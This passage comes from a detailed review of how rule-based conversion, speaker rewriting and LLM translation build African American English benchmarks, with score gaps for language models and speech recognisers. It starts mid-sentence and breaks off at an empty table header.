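The first and last changes do not affect the meaning, but adding "might" often does. "Might could" usually means "might be able to", so the converted sentence is less certain than the original. Suppose an inference test gives the sentence "At six, Ann could swim a mile" and asks whether Ann was able to swim a mile at six. The correct answer is yes. If the program changes the sentence to "At six, Ann might could swim a mile", the answer is no longer certain, but yes is still marked as correct. Morin and Grieve found that speakers sometimes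 use both modals for the same possibility, and in those cases the change is harmless.

### A form at every opportunity

eWAVE's top rating covers forms that are merely widespread as well as obligatory ones, but Multi-VALUE treats every form with that rating as obligatory.

When Multi-VALUE converts text to urban AAE, it always removes "is" and "are" before a noun phrase, producing a null copula. The Jets in Labov's study left out "is" there only 32% of the time.

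Double comparatives are probably a more extreme case. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, used a program that detects AAE features to search 109,234 sentences from CORAAL. It found about 3.7 double comparatives per 10,000 sentences, or about 40 in total. In a sample of TwitterAAE, the rate was 1.1 per 10,000.

These figures can't be compared directly with Multi-VALUE's 100%, because Dunlap and McCoy divided by all sentences, whereas Multi-VALUE's probability applies only to comparatives that could take an extra "more". Dunlap and McCoy did not count those. If there were 100 in every 10,000 sentences, speakers would have doubled about 4% of them, and if there were only 20, about 18%. Speakers could have doubled all of them only if they used words like "older", "bigger" and "better" fewer than four times in 10,000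 sentences, which isn't believable for long interviews about people's lives. So Multi-VALUE almost certainly overuses the form, though nobody can say by how much without a count of those comparatives.

The number of double comparatives is uncertain. Dunlap and McCoy report that their detector was 99% accurate on a small hand-checked sample. But double comparatives are so rare that a detector that never found one would be right on more than 99.9% of CORAAL's sentences, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector finds them.

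Ordinary AAE conversation also has long stretches with none of these forms. De Timmerman and colleagues checked 100 segments of CORAAL, each five turns long, for five features, including the null copula, habitual "be" and negative concord. They found none of the five in 37 segments and more than one of them in only 22. A single converted sentence can contain as many features as several minutes of real conversation. *DialectLLM* (2026) criticises rule-based conversion for this exaggeration. Ziems and colleagues had acknowledged it in both of their papers, and describe the converted benchmarks as stress tests, which are deliberately harder than normal conditions.

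### Who checked the sentences

The VALUE researchers worked with AAE speakers from Atlanta's Black community, who helped design the questions and answered them. The word "acceptable" reminded the speakers of people who call AAE improper, so the researchers asked instead whether the words and their order "make sense". Three speakers judged each of 2,556 pairs. For each rule tested, a majority approved at least 91% of the changes. Unanimous approval was less common, ranging from 58% for "it" or "dey" in place of "there" to 85% for dropped possessive endings. It was 77% for the rules on helping verbs, which include "ain't".

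Multi-VALUE used a larger check, but it gave much less evidence about AAE. Its 72 annotators judged about 19,000 sentence pairs, each seeing only changes from their own dialect. Twenty-nine of the annotators spoke Chicano English, 13 colloquial American English and 11 Indian English. Only one spoke urban AAE. Three people judged each change, so urban AAE speakers were never a majority.

The researchers report accuracy for the 92 rules with at least five different test sentences, and 55 of those rules had no errors. The table shows the results for the forms in the worked example and for the two other uses of "ain't".

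| Feature number and form | Example in the paper | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 78, double comparative | so much more easier to follow | 100% |
| 121, double modal | We might could do that | 91.8% |
| 155, "ain't" for a negated "be" | That ain't fair | 81.8% |
| 156, "ain't" for a negated "have" | I ain't seen them yet | Not reported |
| 157, "ain't" before a main verb | something I ain't know about | Not reported |

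The rule for "ain't" as a form of "be" has the lowest accuracy of the 92 rules, although sentences like "That ain't fair" are very familiar. The paper doesn't explain why. Chicano English speakers probably made many of the judgements, since they were the largest group of annotators and the rule applies to their variety. The 100% accuracy for double comparatives may not reflect AAE speakers' views either, because the score pools annotators from different dialects and the form also occurs in Indian English. "Ain't" for "didn't", the form most distinctive of AAE, has no score.

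Accuracy for single rules also overstates accuracy for whole sentences, because errors accumulate. If each of five changes has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all five will be right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The researchers saw this when annotators checked complete questions, accepting 82.7% of those converted to Chicano English, which has few features that SAE lacks, but only 66.1% of those converted to Indian English, which has many. The researchers did no such check for AAE. Its conversion uses 118 rules, compared with 90 for Indian English, so annotators would be unlikely to accept as many questions as they did for Chicano English.

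In both projects, annotators judged whether the new sentence was grammatical, not whether it kept the original meaning. A benchmark that reuses the original answers needs the meaning to stay the same. An annotator could correctly approve "We might could do that" as grammatical even if the added "might" made the original answer wrong.

### Scores on converted tests

Ziems and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on the SAE version of each task and then tested it on VALUE. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the tasks. For the last column, AAE speakers had either approved each converted sentence or written their own version.

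| Task | SAE | AAE grammar only | AAE grammar and words | AAE checked by speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | 94.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 92.8 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Does this sentence follow from that one? | 83.6 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.1 |

The dialect gaps are small, at most 2.6 percentage points, but part of each gap came from grammar alone. On a fourth, much smaller task, the score rose by 1.4 points after conversion.

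Multi-VALUE has many more rules and different tasks, so its larger gaps are unsurprising. RoBERTa's score for answering questions about a passage fell from 81.8 in SAE to 76.6 in urban AAE, and the score of BERT, a similar model, fell from 77.2 to 71.2. BART-large's score for turning questions into database queries fell from 70.5% to 64.5%. For translation into German, one system's score on a 100-point scale of agreement with human translations fell from 42.6 to 34.2. The paper also gives the question-answering gaps as percentages of the dialect score, so BERT's 6.0-point gap appears as 8.4%.

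Ziems and colleagues looked at 30 wrong answers for each dialect. Negative concord sometimes led a model to switch its answer from yes to no. When the program removed "did" or "is" from a yes-or-no question, models sometimes answered with a noun.

The researchers used Chicano and Indian English to test whether performance on converted text predicts performance on text that people have corrected. For Chicano English the scores were almost the same. For Indian English, RoBERTa scored 76.1 on the converted questions and 77.7 on the corrected ones. The researchers concluded that models should do at least as well on real dialect as on converted tests. That conclusion doesn't carry over to AAE. In VALUE, RoBERTa did slightly worse on text that AAE speakers had checked than on fully converted text, and later work has found larger losses on AAE that people wrote themselves.

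### Which rules cost most

The main strength of rule-based conversion is that it can isolate the effect of a single feature, because a program can apply one rule at a time more reliably than any human rewriter. If two sets of questions differ only in using "ain't" in place of "isn't", then "ain't" caused any difference in scores beyond chance.

Ziems and colleagues used VALUE to test RoBERTa on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They took items the model had answered correctly and counted how often each conversion rule led it to a wrong answer. Negative concord did so in 6.9% of 625 cases, compared with 4.2% for the rules on helping verbs and 2.9% for verb endings. Negative inversion had the highest rate, 9.1%, but that was one error in eleven cases.

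Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used Multi-VALUE to convert about 32,700 questions from three tests, leaving the answer options in SAE. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, SciQ contains science exam questions, and MMLU covers 57 subjects from accounting to religion. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after full conversion to AAE.

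| Test | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 71.3 → 67.8 | 85.4 → 82.7 | 87.7 → 85.9 |
| SciQ | 94.3 → 93.3 | 96.6 → 96.1 | 97.7 → 97.0 |
| MMLU | 34.1 → 34.2 | 61.3 → 59.7 | 71.5 → 69.7 |

These were small models even in 2025, and Pan and colleagues caution that larger and newer ones may behave differently.

They emphasise another measure, which counts only the questions a model had answered correctly in SAE. On this measure, Gemma lost 15.6% of its correct MMLU answers when the program changed the question. Yet its overall MMLU score didn't fall, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Gemma was often guessing on this test, and a model that is guessing will change some answers after any change of wording. VALUE's error rates for single rules have the same problem. It would be better to compare them with the error rate for harmless changes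 within SAE.

Pan and colleagues then applied rules one at a time, focusing on those that Multi-VALUE always applies. The table shows the four AAE rules with a statistically significant loss. The last column is the product of the first two and gives the approximate number of questions lost.

| Rule | Questions it changed | Fall in accuracy (points) | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" for "there" | 1,629 | 3.11 | 51 |
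| "Y'all" for "you" | 1,377 | 1.26 | 17 |
| "Ain't" for a negated "be" | 882 | 1.13 | 10 |
| Null copula before a noun phrase | 5,911 | 0.96 | 57 |

"It" for "there" lowers accuracy the most each time it appears, but the null copula causes about as many additional wrong answers overall because it has more chances to appear. The evidence on "ain't" is weak. If it made no difference, a loss at least this large would still occur about 3% of the time, and Pan and colleagues tested at least twenty rules. Double comparatives are not among the rules with a significant loss, and this comparison excludes double modals because Multi-VALUE doesn't always insert them. In a separate analysis that pooled six dialects, the group of rules for modal verbs lowered accuracy, though less than most other groups.

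Pan and colleagues conclude that "it", "y'all" and the null copula can explain most of the losses in several dialects. This holds only for the questions that each rule changes. Full conversion to AAE made the models miss about 460 more questions on average, while the losses from the four rules in the table add up to about 135. The combined effect of several rules can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. In Singaporean English, the separate losses from dropping prepositions and dropping the copula add up to 0.83 points, but applying both rules together lowered scores by 1.44 points.

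The most damaging rule, which replaces "there" with "it", may also be partly a conversion error. The program turned "is there a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid" into "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid", and GPT-4o-mini changed its answer from no, which was correct, to yes. Some of the Atlanta speakers who checked VALUE had objected to this use of "it" in questions, and every item in the three tests is a question or a problem to solve. The "y'all" rule has a similar problem. The program changed "can you drive with a beer in texas" to "can y'all drive with a beer in texas", although "y'all" normally addresses more than one person and the original question was about people in general. Both rules did lower scores, but some of the loss may come from odd sentences that few AAE speakers would type.

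### What the rules leave out

A conversion program can insert a feature only if the SAE sentence contains enough information to show where it belongs. Habitual "be" is the clearest example of a feature that is hard to place, because SAE "he is working" can refer either to this moment or to a routine. Neither VALUE's eleven rules nor the published list for Multi-VALUE includes habitual "be", though Pan and colleagues give "She always be studying" as an example of a full conversion. Ziems and colleagues explain that SAE grammar often doesn't mark such distinctions. Because of this omission, a model could do well on both benchmarks and still take "he be working" to mean that he is working now.

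The programs also keep the subject matter and style of their sources. GLUE contains a lot of journalism, and some of the Atlanta speakers were not used to seeing dialect in newspaper prose, so they may have marked some grammatical sentences as wrong. eWAVE's descriptions come mainly from speech, and people who write in AAE may spell or use the same forms differently. The Atlanta speakers, for example, disliked the spelling "dey" for "there are", which the researchers had taken from the linguistic literature, and some suggested "dey're" instead.

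## Dialect benchmarks rewritten by speakers or by language models

Researchers can also ask AAE speakers to rewrite test items, or have a language model translate them, instead of writing conversion rules. Speakers can use forms that are hard to place with a program, such as habitual "be", as often as seems natural. A language model can translate tens of thousands of items cheaply. But both methods usually change more than the grammar, which makes a fall in scores harder to explain. Models from 2024 and 2025 generally scored lower on the rewritten items, but the gap ranged from zero to more than 25 points, depending on the task, the prompt and how the researchers made the AAE text.

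### A benchmark written by AAE speakers

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReDial, a set of 1,216 parallel pairs whose SAE items come from seven existing benchmarks.

| Category | Source benchmarks | Items | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | HumanEval, MBPP | 314 | Write a short Python function that passes a set of tests |
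| Logic | LogicBench, FOLIO | 362 | Decide what follows from some statements |
| Maths | GSM8K, SVAMP | 300 | Solve a school word problem |
| Planning | AsyncHow | 240 | Find the shortest time in which someone could finish several steps |

One planning item is about a first fishing trip. The steps are to drive to a shop (10 minutes), compare fishing poles (30), buy a pole (5), buy bait (5), drive to a lake (20) and rent a boat (15). The rules allow buying the pole and the bait at the same time, so the answer is 10 + 30 + 5 + 20 + 15 = 80 minutes. A model that adds up all the steps gets 85.

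The researchers hired thirteen people through a data company to rewrite the items. All described themselves as proficient AAE speakers, and those who worked on the programming items had studied or worked in computer science. The eleven who gave details about themselves were between 23 and 35 years old and had degrees, and nine of them were men. The rewriters had to make each item sound natural without changing numbers, units, equations or names, and they could add or remove filler words. The researchers blocked copying and pasting to keep them from using AI tools.

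Another AAE speaker then edited each item for naturalness, and people who did not speak AAE checked that it kept the essential information. GPT-4o also looked for errors, and the researchers manually reviewed every item it flagged and sent faulty ones back. Only one person wrote each version, so each item reflects one writer's style and one editor's opinion.

### McNemar's test

Lin and colleagues tested 13 models between September and December 2024. The table shows the percentage of questions that six of them answered correctly without special instructions about how to reason.

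| Model | SAE | AAE | Dialect gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8 | 27.4 | 11.4 |

OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, and it had the highest scores and one of the smallest gaps. The average across all 13 models fell from 59.7% to 52.9%.

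Each model answered every question in both dialects, so the researchers could count the answers that changed. They used McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results of this kind. Let b be the number of questions that a model gets right only in SAE, and c the number that it gets right only in AAE. The test ignores questions with the same result in both dialects. If dialect made no difference, b and c would be about equal. The test statistic is

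χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

For example, o1 answered 32 fewer questions correctly in AAE. If it had lost 50 correct answers and gained 18, χ² would be 32² / 68, or about 15, which is very unlikely by chance. If it had lost 150 and gained 118, the gap would be the same, but χ² would be about 3.8, just below the threshold. The test therefore accounts for changes in both directions, whereas the measure that Pan and colleagues emphasised counts only the losses.

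The main results include 25 comparisons, because the researchers tested every model except o1 with two kinds of prompt. At the 5% level, about one of the 25 would look significant by luck even if dialect never mattered. Lin and colleagues therefore applied the Holm correction, which sets the strictest limit for the strongest result (0.05/25) and relaxes it step by step for weaker ones. After this correction, every model except Llama 3 8B still did significantly worse in AAE. Chance does not explain these gaps, but any difference between the two versions of an item could.

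### Where GPT-4o's gap came from

GPT-4o's gap of 11.6 points is equal to 141 questions. The next table converts its scores back into numbers of questions. The last column shows how many it lost when the researchers also told it to think step by step. (In the paper's main table of results, the logic and maths headings are the wrong way round, as the scores for the separate source benchmarks make clear. The labels here are the right ones.)

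| Category | Items | Correct in SAE | Correct in AAE | Lost | Lost with step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 314 | 248 | 239 | 9 | 3 |
| Logic | 362 | 296 | 278 | 18 | 16 |
| Maths | 300 | 280 | 279 | 1 | 9 |
| Planning | 240 | 188 | 75 | 113 | 24 |
| All | 1,216 | 1,012 | 871 | 141 | 52 |

The planning items make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for 113 of the 141 lost questions, or 80%. GPT-4o's score on them fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. On the other 976 items, it lost 28 questions, or 2.9 points.

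The step-by-step prompt raised the number of correct planning answers in AAE from 75 to 159, but hardly changed the number in SAE (188 without it, 183 with it). GPT-4o may have already worked through the steps on the SAE version, but often answered the chattier AAE version immediately. The prompt did not help with the rest of the benchmark, where GPT-4o again lost 28 questions.

Other models had different weak points. Of the 67 questions Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost, 39 were about planning, and it did better on programming in AAE than in SAE. Of the 32 questions o1 lost, only 4 were about planning and 23 were about logic. For the older GPT-4, step-by-step prompting widened the gap from 6.7 points to 11.5. A model's average gap therefore depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of question types and on the wording of the prompt.

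### Speakers, rules and typing errors

Lin and colleagues also converted ReDial's SAE items with Ziems and colleagues' rules. They tested five models on text with more and more AAE features. Scores generally fell as the number of features rose, but even with the most features they usually stayed well above the scores on the speakers' versions. The exception was Phi-3 Mini, a small model, which did worse on the converted text.

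They also tested whether the speakers' versions were difficult only because they were unfamiliar. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For Llama 3.1 70B, it averaged 9.4 on the SAE items and 17.5 on the AAE items. The researchers added typing errors to the SAE items until their perplexity was higher than that of the AAE items. The two larger models tested this way, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium, still did better on the misspelled SAE than on AAE of similar perplexity.

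Lin and colleagues conclude that conversion rules miss much of how people use AAE, including its conversational conventions. To look for these conventions, they identified the pieces of text that best distinguish the AAE versions from the SAE ones. The top five were the apostrophe, "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". How often these appeared in a benchmark item predicted GPT-4o's losses somewhat better than a list of 12 well-known AAE words (correlations of −0.32 and −0.26).

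But "up" often came from phrases such as "wrap it up", where the SAE version used "encode" for putting the answer between two tags. This changes the instructions for giving an answer, and many SAE speakers would also say "wrap it up". The correlations also pool different tasks. If the planning items contain more of these words than the other items, the words could predict GPT-4o's losses without causing them.

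In Lin and colleagues' experiment, models' scores fell more when speakers rewrote the benchmarks than when rules did. The rules may leave out parts of the dialect that models handle poorly, or the speakers may have changed things other than dialect. Both are probably true to some extent.

### Translation by a language model

In *AAVENUE*, Gupta, Yurtseven and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o-mini to translate up to 1,000 items from each of five tests into AAE. They first showed the model sample translations that AAE speakers had approved for VALUE, the rule-based benchmark. The table gives the range of dialect gaps across five GPT and Gemini models.

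| Test | What the model has to do | Dialect gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Decide whether a film review is positive | 0.6 to 2.0 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| COPA | Choose the more likely cause or effect | −0.6 to 2.2 |
| WSC | Decide which noun a pronoun refers to | 0.2 to 3.3 |
| MultiRC | Answer questions that draw on several sentences | 12.5 to 16.2 |

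GPT-4o-mini lost 3.0 points on AAVENUE's version of BoolQ and 1.8 points on the rule-based version by Pan and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different samples and AAVENUE's version includes translated passages as well as questions, so the difference may not come from the conversion method.

The MultiRC gap is several times larger than the others. Its answers depend on details in several sentences, so a translation that drops or blurs one detail can make the original answer wrong. Longer passages also give the translator more chances to do this. Alternatively, models may be worse at connecting sentences in AAE than in Standard English. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

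Gupta and colleagues also conclude that the questions a model got wrong in SAE overlapped little with those it got wrong in AAE. They report the overlap as a share of all questions missed in either dialect. However, in all 25 combinations of model and test, the figure is a little below the percentage of questions the model missed in SAE. On BoolQ, for instance, GPT-4o-mini missed 11.7% of the SAE questions, and the overlap figure is 10.2. This pattern suggests that the figures are actually shares of all questions in the test. If so, models usually missed the same questions in AAE as in SAE, plus some others.

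*EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 12 tests and five varieties of English. GPT-4o translated each item after seeing three example sentences from eWAVE. The researchers then discarded translations that were too close to the original, which they defined as a score of 0.7 or more on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many short word sequences two texts share.

This filter makes the benchmark harder, as the researchers intended, but also less representative, because it removes the many SAE sentences that an AAE speaker would write almost unchanged. For AAE it removed 84% of the HumanEval programming items, leaving 26 of 164. DeepSeek-V3 solved 24 of those 26 items in AAE, or 92.3%, compared with a reported 94.1% in SAE. One more correct answer would have reversed that gap. A single run on 26 items can't produce 94.1%, so the SAE figure must include other items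 or repeated runs.

The table shows some of DeepSeek-V3's scores on EnDive, as percentages.

| Test | SAE | AAE | SAE, step by step | AAE, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 89.5 | 60.9 | 90.3 | 84.1 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 81.7 | 54.8 | 88.4 | 51.6 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 73.6 | 62.3 | 74.2 | 63.6 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 91.5 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 90.1 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.0 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
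| MBPP (programming) | 85.9 | 85.3 | 74.3 | 86.5 |

The two largest gaps probably don't measure dialect alone. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 scored about 60% in each of AAE, Chicano English, Indian English and Jamaican English, although GPT-4o had changed the Indian English items much less than the Jamaican ones. The similar scores suggest a common cause in how the researchers made or presented the translated items. On WSC, DeepSeek-V3's AAE score was close to the 50% expected from guessing. AAVENUE tested five other models on WSC, and none lost more than 3.3 points.

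Gaps that favor AAE are also hard to attribute to dialect. With step-by-step prompts, DeepSeek-V3 scored 12 points higher on MBPP items in AAE than in SAE, mainly because the prompts lowered its SAE score.

Gupta and colleagues later expanded EnDive to seven models. Their project page, *About EnDive*, reports gaps of 3–5% for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest models at the time, and up to 12% for GPT-4o-mini. These figures cover all five varieties, so the gap for AAE alone may differ.

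### When the translator may be biased

Lin and colleagues object that a language model used as a translator may have the same biases researchers are trying to measure. Gupta and colleagues accept that GPT-4o-mini's training data may have affected its translations for AAVENUE. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) also used language models to convert their prompts in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, so the objection applies to their comparison too.

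Such a bias could make the measured gap either too small or too large. If GPT-4o uses only the most familiar AAE forms, its translations will be easier for other models than what AAE speakers write. But if it misuses "done" or "be", or exaggerates the dialect, its translations will be harder to understand than real AAE. The first problem would be worst when researchers test a model on its own translations, as they did with GPT-4o in EnDive.

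The quality checks only partly answer the objection, because language models did much of the checking. In EnDive, GPT-4o rated the fluency of its own AAE translations between 6.0 and 6.8 out of 7. In AAVENUE, GPT-4o-mini preferred its own translations to VALUE's in all nine comparisons, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, from another company, preferred VALUE's in three. The percentages in the MultiRC comparison are all multiples of one seventh, so it may cover only seven passages.

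Human checks were more limited. Ten AAE speakers from the Bronx and Queens gave AAVENUE's translations an average of 7.0 to 7.3 out of 10 for how well they reflected AAE, but did not rate whether they kept the original meaning. In EnDive, native speakers rated 120 translations for fluency, formality and faithfulness to the original, and the AAE ones averaged 6.28 out of 7 on each. These ratings are good evidence about typical translations, but a benchmark with thousands of items per variety could still contain enough mistranslations to produce a gap of two or three points.

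### A small test without a clear gap

Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *That Ain't Right*, compared answers to questions in SAE, AAE and West African Pidgin English, a separate language with much English vocabulary. They took the questions from SQuAD, a collection of factual questions about short passages. They used a free website to convert them to AAE and a translation program to convert them to Pidgin, and a speaker reviewed the results. Three people then marked the answers to 100 questions in each variety, and their judgements agreed closely. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

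| Model | SAE | AAE | West African Pidgin English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45 | 48 | 53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54 | 57 | 64 |
| Grok 2 | 56 | 55 | 69 |

None of the differences between AAE and SAE was statistically significant, and Grok 2 did slightly better in AAE. The rise in errors for Pidgin was significant for GPT-4o-mini and Grok 2.

These results don't contradict ReDial's. With 100 questions, an eight-point increase was not significant and a ten-point increase was, so the test would probably have missed a gap of 6.8 points, ReDial's average. Coggins and colleagues also treated each model's SAE error rate as exact and did not use a paired test such as McNemar's. The models missed about half of the SAE questions, partly because the researchers left out the passages that the questions referred to, and questions that a model can't answer in any variety can't be used to measure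 the effect of dialect.

The converted questions were also much closer to SAE than ReDial's were. One SAE question asked what other factor "is pushing" the Amazon rainforest towards a tipping point, and the AAE version changed this to "what else pushin'", with a null copula and a dropped g. Many AAE speakers might well write it this way, in which case the small gaps may be a fair estimate for short factual questions, but the sample is too small to be sure.

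### What a gap measures

In every benchmark here, the two versions of an item differ in more than grammar. One difference is length. In one ReDial programming item, the SAE version has about 40 words besides the code, and the AAE version has more than 100. The rewriter added "feel me?" and "Aight, Listen", but also explained why each example gives the result it does. The extra words could distract a model or help it. Both o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on the AAE programming items than on the SAE ones.

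Spelling is another difference. *Should LLMs, like, Generate How Users Talk?* divides written dialect into vocabulary, spelling and grammar, and ReDial's rewriters changed all three. They wrote "fo'" for "for" and "'em" for "them", as some AAE speakers do, but they also made typing errors such as "tehn" for "then". In one item, a rewriter wrote that the function's name "gotta python_function", leaving out the "be" that AAE speakers keep after "gotta". Real users make these errors too, so a benchmark may reasonably include them, but they are not features of AAE, and the original SAE items had far fewer.

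The grammar may not always be typical of AAE. A maths item asks how much money "John be missin'" for a school trip. The question concerns a single sum at a single time, so linguists' descriptions of habitual "be" would lead us to expect "John missin'". The rewriter may have overused a well-known feature, as people do when asked to write in dialect, or younger speakers may use "be" more widely than those descriptions allow. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) points out that ReDial's AAE is not naturally occurring, since speakers produced it by rewriting SAE on request.

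The most serious problem is that rewriting can change an item's meaning. One logic item gives the premise that all bears in zoos are not wild, and asks whether it follows that not every bear is wild. The rewriter changed the premise to "All bears in zoos ain't considered wild". People may be mistaken about what they consider wild, so a model that reasons strictly could answer that the conclusion doesn't follow. ReDial would mark that answer wrong. The item had passed several checks.

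A maths item asks for the difference between two cousins' ages. The AAE version asks how many years they have "got between them", which in many varieties of English would mean the total. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to restate the question in SAE before answering, it produced a question about one cousin's age instead. They counted this as a failure to understand AAE, but the AAE wording was ambiguous. Such items could matter a lot for strong models such as o1, which lost few questions. Most of those were in logic, where small changes in wording can change the answer.

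Researchers can also start from real AAE and translate it into SAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* did this with 17,479 tweets, mostly to study how models continue text, and it includes a check for changes in meaning. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into SAE and then translated the result back into AAE. Each test model labelled all three versions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers calculated how often the labels for the AAE and SAE versions matched, counting only tweets whose label survived the round trip and whose back-translation AAE speakers found natural:

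cDGI = P(label of AAE = label of SAE, given that label of AAE = label of back-translation)

Gemma 3's labels matched for 84.9% of all tweets and for 86.6% (with a margin of about three points) of the tweets that passed the check. Most of the disagreement therefore remained after the doubtful translations were removed.

The check can still miss errors. If the SAE version makes an angry tweet sound milder and the back-translation restores the slang, the AAE labels will match despite the change of tone in the SAE text. The check also suits sentiment better than reasoning, because a rewritten maths question can keep the same mood but have a different answer.

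The same paper, citing ReDial and EnDive, states that synthetic AAE underestimates the effects of real dialect. ReDial supports this for rule-based text, but the claim is less certain for translations by language models. DeepSeek-V3 lost 29 points on EnDive's AAE version of GSM8K, while GPT-4o gained about one point on the version that ReDial's speakers wrote. The two teams tested different models, but translations can clearly produce a large gap and don't always hide one.

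A stronger design would add a third version of each item, in casual SAE of about the same length as the AAE version. The difference in scores between the two casual versions would then come mostly from dialect, and the difference between casual and formal SAE would measure the effect of style. AAE speakers would still have to check that all three versions have the same answer.

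## Errors in speech recognition, parsing and toxicity detection

The benchmarks in the last two sections gave models text, but a speech recogniser has to work out the words from sound, so pronunciation matters as well as grammar. Its mistakes also carry over into any program that uses the transcript. In 2020, researchers found that commercial recognisers made about twice as many errors on Black speakers in the United States as on white speakers. Later systems make fewer errors overall, but there is little evidence that the gap between varieties reliably closes. Software that processes text has also had trouble with AAE, and toxicity filters have often flagged harmless AAE as offensive.

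### Word error rate

Researchers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate (WER). A program lines up the recogniser's transcript with one that a person made, in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and calculates

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript. A lower rate is better. A recogniser that adds many words can score above 100%.

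Mojarad and Tang give the example of a speech recogniser turning "be comin'" into "became". The same mistake would turn "They be coming home late" into "They became home late".

| Person's transcript | They | be | coming | home | late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's transcript | They | became | (nothing) | home | late |
| Error | none | replaced | left out | none | none |

There are two errors in five words, so the WER is 40%.

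WER counts every word error equally, regardless of its effect on meaning. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, point out that a recogniser could turn "I be in my office by 7:30" into "I'll be in my office by 7:30". That is one error in seven words, or 14%, but it changes the meaning from a routine to a plan. WER also depends on how the reference transcript was written. If the reference has "she tall" and the recogniser writes "she is tall", the added word produces a WER of 50%. That addition might be welcome in a dictated business letter but would not be in a court transcript.

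### Five commercial recognisers in 2020

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black speakers from CORAAL and 42 white speakers from a Californian collection. They cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched 2,141 from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%.

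The difference is larger for unusable transcripts. If a transcript is unusable when its WER is above 50%, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets fell into this category, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

The recognisers' error rates varied with how people spoke, not simply with their race. Among Black speakers, the median WER was 38% in Princeville, a small town in North Carolina, 31% in Washington, DC, and only 20% in Rochester, New York, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. To find out why, a linguist listened to 50 snippets from each of the three places and counted the AAE features in grammar and pronunciation. Dividing the count by the number of words gives the dialect density. For example, one Princeville speaker said "it done changed name", with perfective "done" and no plural -s, in a 13-word snippet that also had three AAE pronunciations, giving a density of 5/13,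 or 0.38. The average density was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester, the same order as the error rates. The men used more AAE features than the women and also had a higher WER, at 41% against 30%.

The main weakness of the comparison is that all the Black speakers lived in the East and all the white speakers in California. The recordings also differed, since the Princeville interviews were on cassette tape. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, argue that recording quality and language vary together across CORAAL's locations, which makes their effects hard to separate.

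Google's own data suggest that the recordings don't explain the whole gap. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification* (Garg, Huo and colleagues, 2023) measured a Google recogniser on spoken search queries, identifying likely AAE by the query's region and by a program that classified dialect from the audio. The WER was 6.5% for AAE and 5.2% for mainstream American English. On queries from the 70 largest metropolitan areas, it was 6.6% and 4.3%. These gaps are much smaller than the 16 points in the interviews, as one would expect for short queries like those the recogniser was trained on. The AAE figures cover only speech that the program classified as AAE, and it may have missed speakers whose pronunciation was less distinctive.

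### Pronunciation or grammar?

Many recognisers combine a language model with an acoustic model, which matches sounds to possible words. Koenecke and colleagues looked for the source of the gap in three steps:

1. They checked whether the recognisers lacked the right vocabulary. Between 98% and 99% of the words that both groups used appeared somewhere in the recognisers' transcripts, so missing words could not explain the gap.
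2. They checked whether language models found the Black speakers' sentences harder to predict. They could not examine the companies' own models, so they used public ones. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had an average perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' snippets and 55 on the white speakers', which means that it predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better.
3. They found 206 short phrases that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, such as "and my mother was a", and compared the error rates.

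The table shows the WER on the identical phrases.

| Recogniser | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
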